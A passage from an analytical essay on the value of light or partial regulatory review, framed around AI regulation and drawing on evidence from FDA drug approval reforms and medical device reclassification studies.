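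Even some critics of heavier regulation accept this argument. The Stanford HAI brief that warns against licensing recommends incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight, because they let officials learn about risks and verify companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* makes a similar case for the European rule requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Regulators can't step up oversight of a danger they don't know about. But if "serious incident" is defined narrowly, they could still know almost as little as before.

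Regulators also need practice. Stanford HAI estimates that a licensing scheme for AI would take months, if not years, to set up, since it needs a dedicated agency and agreed criteria. A government that waits to review anything until it can do so deeply may have nobody to do the work. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* lists this among the benefits of a public standards body like Britain's AI Security Institute, which can settle who will oversee companies and help work out which stronger rules would be worth having. I find this persuasive only where reviewers get to examine the product, since people who only check paperwork learn little about how to do a deeper review.

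Light regulation does not have to rely on a fixed test that companies can learn to pass. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour management-based regulation for AI, which requires companies to run their own systems for finding and controlling risks. They compare it to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement but protects other people only if someone holds the handle firmly. The approach is flexible, but it still needs overseers who can tell whether a company's system works in practice or is only well documented.

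### Using a quick check to trigger a deeper one

A shallow review may be most useful for deciding which products need a deep one. The weak test described earlier flags 60% of defective products and 40% of safe ones. Suppose it takes half a month, and every product it flags then gets the twelve-month review that finds 90% of hard defects.

Of 100 products, five are defective. The quick test flags three of these and 38 of the 95 safe ones. Giving those 41 products a deep review prevents 2,700 units of expected harm. Subtracting 1,476 units for the wait and 150 for the quick test leaves a net value of about 10.7 units per product, compared with 9 for deep review of all 100 and zero for no review. The quick test was useless as a basis for approval, but the best option uses it to choose which products get a deep review. Two defective products still go on sale without one.

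This works only if the reviewers have the staff and legal power to follow up. If they lack either, the quick test costs 150 units and prevents nothing.

The evidence on whether weak laws lead to stronger ones is limited. A weak law might get politicians used to regulating, or it might let them say that they have already dealt with the problem. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* found examples in both directions. It also cites a 1983 meta-analysis that found mixed results for the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The AI Now Institute mainly fears that a federal law might require only basic disclosure and also stop American states from demanding more, which would block deeper review whatever the law's effect on public opinion.

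### What each side predicts

The two claims against partial review predict different things, and so do the replies.

| Evidence | If partial review is poor value | If it lowers safety | If it is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after a regulator makes review lighter | Rises by less than earlier access is worth | Falls | Rises by more than earlier access is worth |
| Makers' own safety work under review | Changes little | Declines | Improves |
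| Warnings from reviewers | Rarely change a decision | Reassure people wrongly or distract from worse dangers | Lead to fixes, deeper checks or better rules |

If the critics are right that partial review gives false assurance, serious failures should also be common in products that passed a review without anyone independently testing the claim that mattered. Companies should take less care once they know that nobody will review their products, if the defenders are right that review deters carelessness.

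Both sides would expect safety to stay about the same if an agency only shortened its queue. They disagree about the effect of changing the examination itself, for example by accepting a comparison with an older product instead of a new trial, or by letting the maker's own engineers sign off on the design.

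## What has faster and slower review of medicines done to safety?

The United States has deepened and sped up its review of medicines over the past century, and economists and political scientists have studied how the changes affected patients. Most reforms since 1992 have shortened the time the FDA takes to read an application, which is a fairly small part of the wait for a new drug.

### From first human trial to decision

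After animal tests, a company files its plan for human trials with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. According to the FDA, a Phase I trial typically gives the drug to 20 to 100 people over several months. Phase II typically involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase III supplies the main evidence that the drug works, and usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

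The company then applies for approval. FDA staff first spend up to 60 days checking that nothing essential is missing. The review itself takes six to ten months (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*), and outside experts say no other country's is faster. The six-month target is for "priority" drugs, which promise a real advance on existing treatments. FDA then either approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, so some drugs go through more than one round of review.

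DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that a successful drug takes about 97 months to get from its first human test to approval. The company spends 81 of those months on trials and preparing its application, and the FDA's decision takes the other 16, including any repeat rounds of review. Cutting a ten-month review to two months would shorten the whole wait by only about 8%. Any much larger saving has to come from the trials, which also produce the evidence.

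### How two laws deepened review

The 1938 law was fairly easy to satisfy because a company could start selling its drug if the FDA did not object in time. In the late 1950s the agency still approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*.

The 1962 law gave FDA reviewers more time, made companies wait for the agency's approval, and required them to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. Reviewers now had to judge effectiveness as well as safety and had better evidence on both, but the process slowed down. Grabowski and Wang write in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that by the late 1980s a typical drug took more than 12 years to get from first synthesis to approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review.

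The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the 1962 law than they had gained. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman thought few of the missing drugs would have been useless, because doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that didn't work. The law also wasn't needed to stop thalidomide, the drug that prompted it, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 law.

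The fall in new drugs began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that, between the beginning and end of the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and about a third in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

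Peltzman may also have overrated how well the older drugs worked. After 1962 the FDA had to re-review the products it had approved on safety alone, and it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 to be ineffective. If the drugs that never appeared were similar, about three in ten would have been ineffective, and their absence was no loss.

### The law that bought speed

By the late 1980s patients were complaining about the wait, and AIDS activists in particular pressed FDA to move faster. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies agreed to pay a fee for each application. For an application with clinical data, the fee was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004. FDA would spend the money on reviewing new drugs, and in return it promised to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve. Congress later cut the twelve-month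 target to ten months.

Reviews soon became faster, by 50% according to the economist Mary Olson. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in the early 1990s to 14.2 months in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law, with most of that effect in its first five years.

Extra staff seem to have done a lot to speed up reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews got 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of funding mattered much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies.

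PDUFA could have made drugs either safer or more dangerous. More reviewers can do the same work sooner, but a deadline may push them to do less of it. The law did not change the requirement for trials, and the average number of patients in them rose while FDA's reviews got faster.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of the deadlines. His 2008 paper with Zucker and Avorn showed that after 1992 the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), approvals had not clustered at those points in the previous four decades.

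Drugs approved in the two months before their review deadlines also had severe safety problems more often. The paper counted a drug as having such a problem if its maker or a regulator withdrew it, or if it received a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the two months before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress...* reports that 14% of those 97 had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the rest.

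FDA disputed the data, citing different approval dates for some drugs and warnings that the researchers had missed. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that FDA's own records were missing many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had a severe problem instead of about 13, so the deadlines might account for only eight or nine drugs in over a decade.

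The deadlines might also account for none of the added risk. Reviewers could be holding on to the most difficult drugs for as long as possible, and those drugs would be riskier whatever the deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors checked for this and found that drugs approved near the deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have needed an outside advisory panel. Drugs approved after the deadline also did better, although one would expect the hardest cases to take longest. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation, but reviewers may recognise a difficult drug from details that aren't in any dataset.

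Janet Woodcock, who then ran drug evaluation at FDA, called the review deadlines "guidelines", and another official had authorised managers to miss them. Carpenter argues that reviewers still rush because investors, analysts and patient groups all start criticising FDA when a date passes, and the agency cares a great deal about its reputation. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models this kind of pressure and finds that its effect isn't proportional. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty for lateness could make the errors four times as large.

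Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the same pattern over a longer period. Based on records of FDA's advisory committees, they suspected that the pattern arises in the final stage of review, when officials settle the label's wording and decide how to manage known risks. If that is right, FDA may often have been correct to approve the drug but done too little to warn doctors about its risks. A few more weeks of review could then help a lot, even without another trial.

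### Did drugs become less safe overall?

The extra staff under PDUFA might have offset the deadline effect, so that effect alone doesn't show whether the law made drugs less safe on average. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the law, with up to 16 years of follow-up. It found 21.2 new black-box warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs before the law and 26.7 after, but could not establish that the law caused the increase.

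Other researchers found no change. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, looked only at withdrawals and found them about as common after the law as before. Grabowski and Wang counted reports of serious side effects from new drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, covering each drug's launch year and the next two years. They found no link between these reports and review time after allowing for how novel each drug was, how widely doctors used it and how long it had already been available in other countries.

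By contrast, a 2002 study by Olson, as summarised by Grabowski and Wang, linked the shorter reviews of 1990 to 1995 with more side effects that killed patients or put them in hospital. A second study by Olson, in 2004, found that priority drugs were riskier than standard ones.

| Study | What it compared | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | Approvals near the deadline and at other times | Withdrawals and black-box warnings | 15% against 5% |
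| *Era of faster FDA drug approval* | Drugs approved after and before the law | Withdrawals and new black-box warnings | 26.7 against 21.2 per 100 drugs |
| Berndt and colleagues | Drugs approved after and before the law | Withdrawals | No change |
| Olson | Faster and slower reviews, 1990 to 1995 | Reports of serious side effects | More after faster reviews |
| Grabowski and Wang | Faster and slower reviews, 1992 to 2002 | Reports of serious side effects | No link after adjustment |

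One reason for the disagreement is that withdrawals are too rare to show much. Suppose the FDA approves 330 drugs before a reform and 330 after it, and that about 2.5% of drugs, or eight in each group, are normally withdrawn. Even if the reform doubled the number to 16, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. An unchanged withdrawal rate is therefore weak evidence that the reform had no effect on safety.

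Monitoring for side effects also changed over time. If doctors and regulators get better at noticing side effects, warnings will become more common even if the drugs are as safe as before, which could explain the increase from 21.2 to 26.7. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian approvals, points out that better monitoring could also hide a decline in safety. Canadian reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions roughly doubled. Yet the share of drugs withdrawn stayed the same, possibly because review before release had become less strict.

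The studies also differ in what they count as an effect of speed. Before the mid-1990s, most new drugs went on sale in Europe or elsewhere first, and American reviewers could see how patients there were doing. Faster American reviews helped to end this. Grabowski and Wang find that drugs with a shorter lag behind other countries cause more serious side effects in the United States, but they adjust for this lag when they estimate the effect of review speed. Their result therefore suggests that reviewing an application faster does little harm by itself. Getting drugs sooner could still do harm, because patients in the first country to sell a drug take it before its rare side effects are known.

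These results are compatible. A larger staff can probably review medicines faster without missing much, a fixed deadline makes some decisions worse, and launching early means giving up evidence from other countries. The first effect is the best supported, and the size of the other two is still uncertain.

### Was the extra speed worth it?

Even if PDUFA did let more dangerous drugs through, patients may have benefited overall. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to measure the benefit of earlier access and the harm from dangerous drugs in the same units, much as the net-value formula does. They used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted to the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

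To estimate the harm, they assumed that PDUFA had caused every safety withdrawal after 1992 and that the withdrawn drugs had done no good. On those assumptions, patients lost about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the gain.

The comparison favors faster review less strongly if a year of life is valued more highly or if only patients' gains are counted. The headline gain is based on a value of $100,000 per year of life, but the paper considers values up to $300,000, which would reduce the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 years. More than a third of the dollar gain is profit for drug companies. Patients' share was $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 years of life at $100,000 each, and the bottom of that range is slightly below the estimated harm.

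The paper calls its 56,000 an "extreme upper bound", but the figure counts only harm from drugs that were later withdrawn, not from those that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. But blaming PDUFA for every withdrawal must overstate its effect, since some drugs failed before 1992 too. Faster review probably did more good than harm, though by a smaller margin than the headline figures imply.

### Approving drugs on early signs of benefit

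PDUFA mainly sped up FDA's review of the evidence, while accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, reduces the evidence a company needs before it can start selling a drug. It is open to drugs for serious diseases that lack a good treatment. The company can win approval by showing an effect on a "surrogate" measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer trial might measure how long tumours take to grow rather than how long patients live, which can save years. FDA can then require further trials to confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale.

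Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed up 46 uses of cancer drugs that FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After about six years, FDA had given full approval to 29 of them, ten were no longer approved, and seven were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of the 46. FDA had based some of the full approvals on another surrogate, so a drug can have full approval without a trial showing that it lengthens or improves patients' lives.

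It can take years to learn whether a drug approved early works. FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but FDA didn't remove the drug from the market until 2023, after women had been receiving it for 12 years.

Approving drugs early can be reasonable even if some are later withdrawn, when most of them turn out to work and patients would die before the full trials ended. But companies have to finish the later trials, and a company that is already selling the drug has little reason to hurry. The American record on follow-up studies is poor, with 26 of 85 completed when they were counted. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, which should help.

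### Decisions in one or two months

In June 2025 FDA announced a much more ambitious cut in its review time. It promised a decision in one to two months for selected drugs that receive a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug can qualify by meeting any of five national priorities, including large unmet medical needs, American manufacturing and affordability. The legal standard for approval stays the same. Companies submit parts of the application early, so some of the time saved comes from starting the review sooner rather than reading faster.

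McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. Nine more drugs remained in the programme, and McGovern doesn't account for the other one. Several of the approved drugs reached patients at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have.

Some of these were easy cases. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* reports that many of the vouchers went to products that weren't new, such as approved drugs proposed for a new use. A former FDA official told Axios that some of those reviews would probably have taken less than ten months anyway. Perrone was also told that staff had deliberately recommended early candidates they could check quickly.

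Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that FDA delayed its reviews of two drugs in January 2026. Reviewers had received reports of serious side effects, including a death, among patients taking the diabetes drug Tzield. They were also worried about the trial data for bitopertin, a drug for a blood disorder, and the risk that it would be abused. Reviewers could evidently still slow a drug down when they found something alarming. That is reassuring, but we can learn little from these cases about problems reviewers might have found with more time.

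Perrone spoke to seven current or recent FDA staff who were uneasy about the programme. Eli Lilly had expected a decision on its obesity pill within two months, which left no time for the usual 60-day check that the application was complete. The company asked for the check to take one week, and FDA settled on two. One person involved said that data on the pill's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. FDA approved the pill later in 2026.

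It was also unclear who made the decisions. Perrone reports that a committee of senior officials voted on approvals and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. The FDA says the committee only discusses the reviewers' findings and the usual drug or biologics centre decides. People with direct knowledge said two senior officials declined to sign off on voucher approvals because they doubted that the process was legal.

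The programme also lacked the large increase in reviewers that had made PDUFA work. FDA got that increase along with its deadlines in the 1990s, but when the vouchers arrived, its drug centre had lost 20% of its staff within a year. Aaron Kesselheim, one of the researchers who followed up the cancer drugs, told Perrone that FDA could not do its normal detailed review in one to two months and did not have the resources to try.

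The FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. Career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine remaining drugs, and the two most recent approvals did not go through the committee of senior officials.

It is too early to say whether the voucher drugs are less safe. FDA approved the first of them in December 2025, and serious warnings often come years after approval. There may also be too few drugs to tell. If the 12 had the same record as other drugs approved since 1992, about three would eventually receive a black-box warning or be withdrawn, and chance alone could easily produce five or six.

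## What happened when medical devices moved to lighter review?

Most reforms of drug review changed how quickly FDA reviewed the evidence. For medical devices, FDA has also changed how much evidence it requires, by moving whole types of device into classes with lighter review. Some types moved from deep to intermediate review, and others from intermediate review to almost none. Their later safety records help show whether intermediate review is worth having.

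### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976. The agency sorts devices into more than 5,000 types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and puts each type into one of three classes by risk.

Class I is for low-risk products like tongue depressors. About 41% of device types are in this class (Rogers, 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). For roughly nine in ten of those types, the company only has to register with the FDA before selling them.

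Class II devices pose moderate risk and make up about 56% of device types, including powered wheelchairs and the metal nails surgeons use to mend broken shinbones. Most of these products reach the market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the law. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It can often do this with laboratory tests and a written comparison, without testing the device on patients.

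Class III is for high-risk products like pacemakers and contains about 2% of device types. These devices generally need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial. The trials vary in quality. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices assigned patients to treatments at random. Between 2008 and 2017, FDA approved about 31 new devices a year this way and cleared about 2,825 a year through 510(k).

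The 510(k) process is an example of intermediate review. The company prepares a file and waits while reviewers mostly check whether the new device resembles an older one, which may itself have been cleared the same way. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, judged the process insufficient to assure safety and recommended phasing it out.

### What the reviews cost

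The usual cost figures come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), a survey of 204 companies. The companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device from concept to clearance, including $24 million on stages linked to FDA. Clearance took ten months from the first filing. A device that needed premarket approval cost $94 million, with $75 million of that linked to FDA.

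These figures are probably too high for a typical device. Industry and investor groups supported the survey, only about a fifth of the target companies replied, and companies with a grievance had more reason to reply. The survey also counts all clinical trials as an FDA-linked cost, not just the extra ones the agency required. Most 510(k) devices need no trial, and Makower and colleagues accept that their respondents were probably working on novel products that needed one.

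According to FDA records, the average 510(k) decision came 98 days after filing. That figure is probably too low, because it excludes the time a company loses when it withdraws an application and starts again. The agency also rejected the survey's comparison with Europe, where companies reported waiting only seven months. In FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010), a spokesman objected that companies approach FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European reviewers.

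A later estimate by Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) is much higher, at $526.4 million, but it covers the development of a complex class III device and includes failed projects and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. None of these figures shows the cost of review alone. The $24 million and ten months are best read as the money and time a start-up spends on testing and review combined for an unusually novel class II device.

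### Comparing devices that changed class

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied devices that the FDA moved to classes with lighter review. The agency moved twelve types from class III to class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. It moved a larger group, including ventilator tubing, from class II to class I in 1996 and 1998. The main analysis excludes moves from class III that companies requested, since a company might time its request to suit a product it was already developing.

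Rogers compares the change in each reclassified device type with the change over the same years in types that were not reclassified. Comparing only before and after would be misleading, because patents and injury reports were rising across the industry. If injury reports rose by five a year for reclassified types and by eight for the others, the estimated effect of reclassification would be a reduction of three a year.

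The choice of comparison group matters, so Rogers uses three. The first matches each reclassified device type with the two types that never changed class and had the most similar records over the previous five years. The second uses devices for similar ailments, comparing daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear ones, for example. The third uses types that FDA reclassified only after the study period, which the agency must eventually have thought suitable for the same treatment. Before reclassification, the reclassified types were not already diverging from the comparison types.

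Companies also found it hard to predict when the FDA would act, so they are less likely to have changed their plans in advance. The contact lens decision, for example, took about a decade, partly because the evidence for it was in confidential applications from manufacturers.

The table gives the main estimates.

| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up about 140% | Up about 63%, but possibly by chance |
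| New firms filing patents | Up about 164% | Up about 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down about 27% |
| Reports of hospitalisation | Up by about 3 a year per device type | Down 61% to 71% from the expected level |
| Reports of death | Up by about 0.9 a year per device type, but uncertain | Down 40% to 70% from the expected level, but uncertain |

Companies had been submitting about one new device a year for each device type in class III, and moving a type out of the class added about three more. The new patents also received two to three times as many citations, so companies weren't just filing more trivial ones. Firms with the least FDA experience increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This supports the argument that the fixed costs of review protect established companies.

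The safety results for these moves are harder to interpret. Rogers concludes that serious harm did not systematically change, which seems a little generous. Before the move, the average device type had one report of hospitalisation every four years. The main estimate is an increase of three reports a year, and the other two comparisons give almost the same figure with more uncertainty. Greater use of the devices could explain the increase, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to data on medical procedures, too few to work out the risk per patient. Moving from deep to intermediate review may therefore have made these devices more dangerous or only increased their use.

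More surprisingly, when device types moved out of class II, reports of serious harm fell relative to the comparison devices. The chance that a device type had at least one new patent mentioning safety roughly doubled. Procedures using the devices also became cheaper, although the price data cover only 15 types. Rogers estimated that prices fell by about 27% when an AI model matched devices to procedures, and by about 13% when human experts did the matching.

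If these estimates are right, ending the intermediate review under Section 510(k) made patients safer, at least in the case of these products.

### Losing the compliance defence

Rogers's explanation is that the review had been protecting companies from lawsuits. A company sued by an injured patient could argue that it had met the government's requirements, and in the early 1990s American courts often accepted this compliance defence for 510(k) devices. Once FDA moved a product to class I, its maker had no such clearance to cite and so had more to fear from a jury.

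Suppose a safety improvement costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million court award by two percentage points. A company with $500 million in assets saves $2 million on average by making the improvement, so it should go ahead. If a compliance defence blocks the lawsuit, the improvement saves it nothing in court. A company with only $10 million in assets has little reason to act even without the defence, because it can lose no more than it owns and so its expected saving is only $200,000.

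If this explanation is right, large companies should improve more than small ones, and Rogers finds that they did. Among the largest third of firms in the data, the chance of patenting a safety improvement rose by more than 150%. Smaller firms responded less, and serious harm also fell less among them. However, the data on assets cover only publicly traded companies, so many of the smallest manufacturers are missing.

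In 2015 FDA moved more than 200 further device types from class II to class I. Most of their makers were already open to lawsuits, so the move ended 510(k) review without removing much protection from lawsuits. Rogers finds no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls, as the lawsuit explanation predicts. New firms also entered quickly. Even if that explanation is wrong, the result is useful evidence that ending 510(k) review for well-understood products need not cause a noticeable rise in harm.

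Other research supports the idea that companies respond to legal protection. The Supreme Court strengthened that protection for class III devices in 2008, in a case that began when a Medtronic catheter ruptured in a patient's artery. *Health Law* (2010) reports that the patient, Charles Riegel, developed a heart block, went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic and lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the court ruled 8 to 1 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims, including those for negligent design or testing, if they would impose requirements beyond the FDA's.

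Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories then rose relative to those in low-risk ones. Manufacturers seem to have become more willing to sell the products most likely to get them sued, which suggests that they pay attention to the compliance defence. The finding doesn't show that the devices were badly made, since some risky devices save lives.

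### Is the fall in harm real?

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, the economist Matthew Fiedler points out a serious problem with the injury data in an earlier version of Rogers's study. The FDA's database was expanding just as many of the devices moved to class I. It added reports from hospitals and other users in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996.

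This could create an apparent improvement. Suppose one type of device has 0.1 reports of serious injury a year and another has 0.2, and then the database starts to capture ten times as many reports. The first type rises by 0.9 to one report a year, and the second rises by 1.8 to two. Comparing the increases makes the first type appear to have improved by 0.9 reports a year, even though neither device has changed. Matching devices with similar records helps, but when reports are this rare, two types can look alike by chance.

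Before the move to class I, the average device type had 0.14 reports of hospitalisation a year, yet the main published estimate is a fall of 1.77. Reports can't fall below zero, so the estimate must mostly reflect a large rise in reports for the comparison devices that the reclassified ones didn't share.

Rogers answers some of this in the December 2025 version. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers, which did not suddenly enter the database in 1996, also fell after the moves. For the device types where injury reports could be divided by the number of procedures, the result was similar or slightly stronger. The increase in safety patents doesn't depend on the database. Recalls of the reclassified devices eventually fell to about half the level of the comparison group, but the recall data begin only in 2000, so they can't show whether the two groups had similar rates before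 the moves.

The 2015 result fits both explanations for the earlier fall in harm, fear of lawsuits and the change in the database, so it doesn't help decide between them. Under either one, the 2015 moves should have had no effect, because the lawsuits were already possible and the database didn't change in the same way that year.

The legal timing also fits Rogers's account poorly. The Supreme Court decided *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, the same year as the first large group of moves to class I. According to *In the Shadows of Lohr* (2009), the court held that patients could sue over 510(k) devices because a finding of substantial equivalence was not a federal safety requirement. Devices that stayed in class II therefore also lost much of their protection from lawsuits, and those that FDA moved in 1998 had less protection to lose. Rogers's account works only if a good deal of the protection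 survived the ruling, or if companies were slow to react to it.

There is fairly good evidence that moving these products out of intermediate review did not make them more dangerous. They plausibly became safer, though it is less certain that lawsuits were the reason. If Rogers is right that they were, a government could get the same benefit by keeping the review and abolishing the compliance defence. That would also stop a shallow review from giving companies legal cover for problems the reviewers never looked for, which is one way such a review can lower safety.

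### Old products and new ones

For the 1998 moves, FDA wanted devices with well-understood characteristics and no recent reports of deaths. It also wanted any change in a device to be either easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. A regulator that picks its safest products for lighter review should expect fewer problems than one that picks at random.

Fiedler therefore doubts that the results for moves out of class III would apply to other class III devices, which have very different risks. He is less worried about the moves to class I, but asks why FDA originally put the reclassified devices and their supposed matches in different classes. He also questions attempts to estimate social benefit from the rise in patents. Rogers's current estimate of that benefit, about $53 million a year for each reclassified device type, depends heavily on the assumed value of a patent.

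The effect also depended on the age of the technology. Rogers estimates that moving a device from class III to class II increased the share of injury reports that were serious if the device had been around for less than about 30 years, and reduced it for older devices. For moves from class II to class I, the effect reversed at about 63 years. Engineers and doctors are still discovering how a new technology fails, so a company may not know which precautions to take even if it fears a lawsuit.

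These ages are rough. The 30-year figure comes from about 25 device types, and for moves to class I, the link with age was too weak to rule out chance when Rogers measured harm differently. Still, more than 80% of current class III types are over 30 years old, so FDA may have many candidates for lighter review. This evidence does not support lighter review of technologies only a few years old, such as frontier AI.

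Rogers also suggests making small companies carry liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for injuries has a reason to check the product and charge more for a dangerous one. This might allow lighter review sooner, although an insurer would also struggle to price a risk that nobody understands yet.

### Why recall rates mislead

Recalls seem to offer a simpler test. Dubin and colleagues followed 28,556 devices that entered the American market between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, companies had recalled 10.7% of the 510(k) devices and 27.1% of those with premarket approval. The FDA numbers recalls in the opposite order from devices, so Class I recalls are the most serious. They involve a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). Companies had issued Class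 I recalls for 0.8% of the 510(k) devices and 5.2% of those with premarket approval.

The FDA requires approval for the most dangerous devices, and a faulty pacemaker is much more likely to kill someone than a faulty wheelchair. Approved devices also get more follow-up studies, so someone is more likely to notice a fault. For both reasons, a worse safety record among approved devices would not show that lighter review produces safer ones.

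The two figures also count devices differently. A company that significantly changes a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, and the changed version counts as another device. Companies submit changes to an approved device as "supplements", and any later recall is counted under the original device, so the 27.1% is in effect a recall rate for whole families of devices. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* covers 373 approved devices with 10,766 supplements, about 29 each, and reports that devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled.

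Critics of 510(k) can make the opposite mistake if they cite only its share of recalls. About 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so had 99% of all the devices, so 510(k) devices were not overrepresented among the recalls.

Comparing devices that went through the same process is more useful. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that won premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35.2% of them had a serious recall by July 2025, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

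About 72% of the recalls had causes that arose before the device went on sale, most often in its design. Reviewers had therefore missed many existing faults, even in FDA's deepest form of device review. They may not have been able to find them all, since some faults are rare or slow to do harm.

Most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls. One exception was whether the trial had a comparison group. Companies issued a Class I recall for 33.3% of devices tested without a comparison group and 6.3% of those tested against a group of patients treated at the same time. Trials with a comparison group may have caught more problems. It is also possible that companies skip the comparison group when a device is for very sick patients, whose treatment is riskier anyway.

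### Faults that pass from one device to the next

Under review by comparison, a new device can pass because it is similar to an older one, even if both have the same design fault.

The law allows a company to use a predicate that has had a Class I recall. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as similar devices with other predicates.

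In Schmitt's *Expert* (2023), a trade press interview, Eric Henry, who advises companies on compliance at the law firm King & Spalding, objects that a recall doesn't make a predicate permanently unsafe. He points out that the maker may have fixed the fault, or the fault may have come from a later change that the new device didn't copy. "Recall" also covers repairs and corrections, and often doesn't mean taking the product off the market. These are fair objections to treating every recalled predicate as bad, but they don't explain why the later devices did so much worse, especially when the comparison counts only the most serious recalls. A reviewer could at least ask the company to show that it had not copied the fault.

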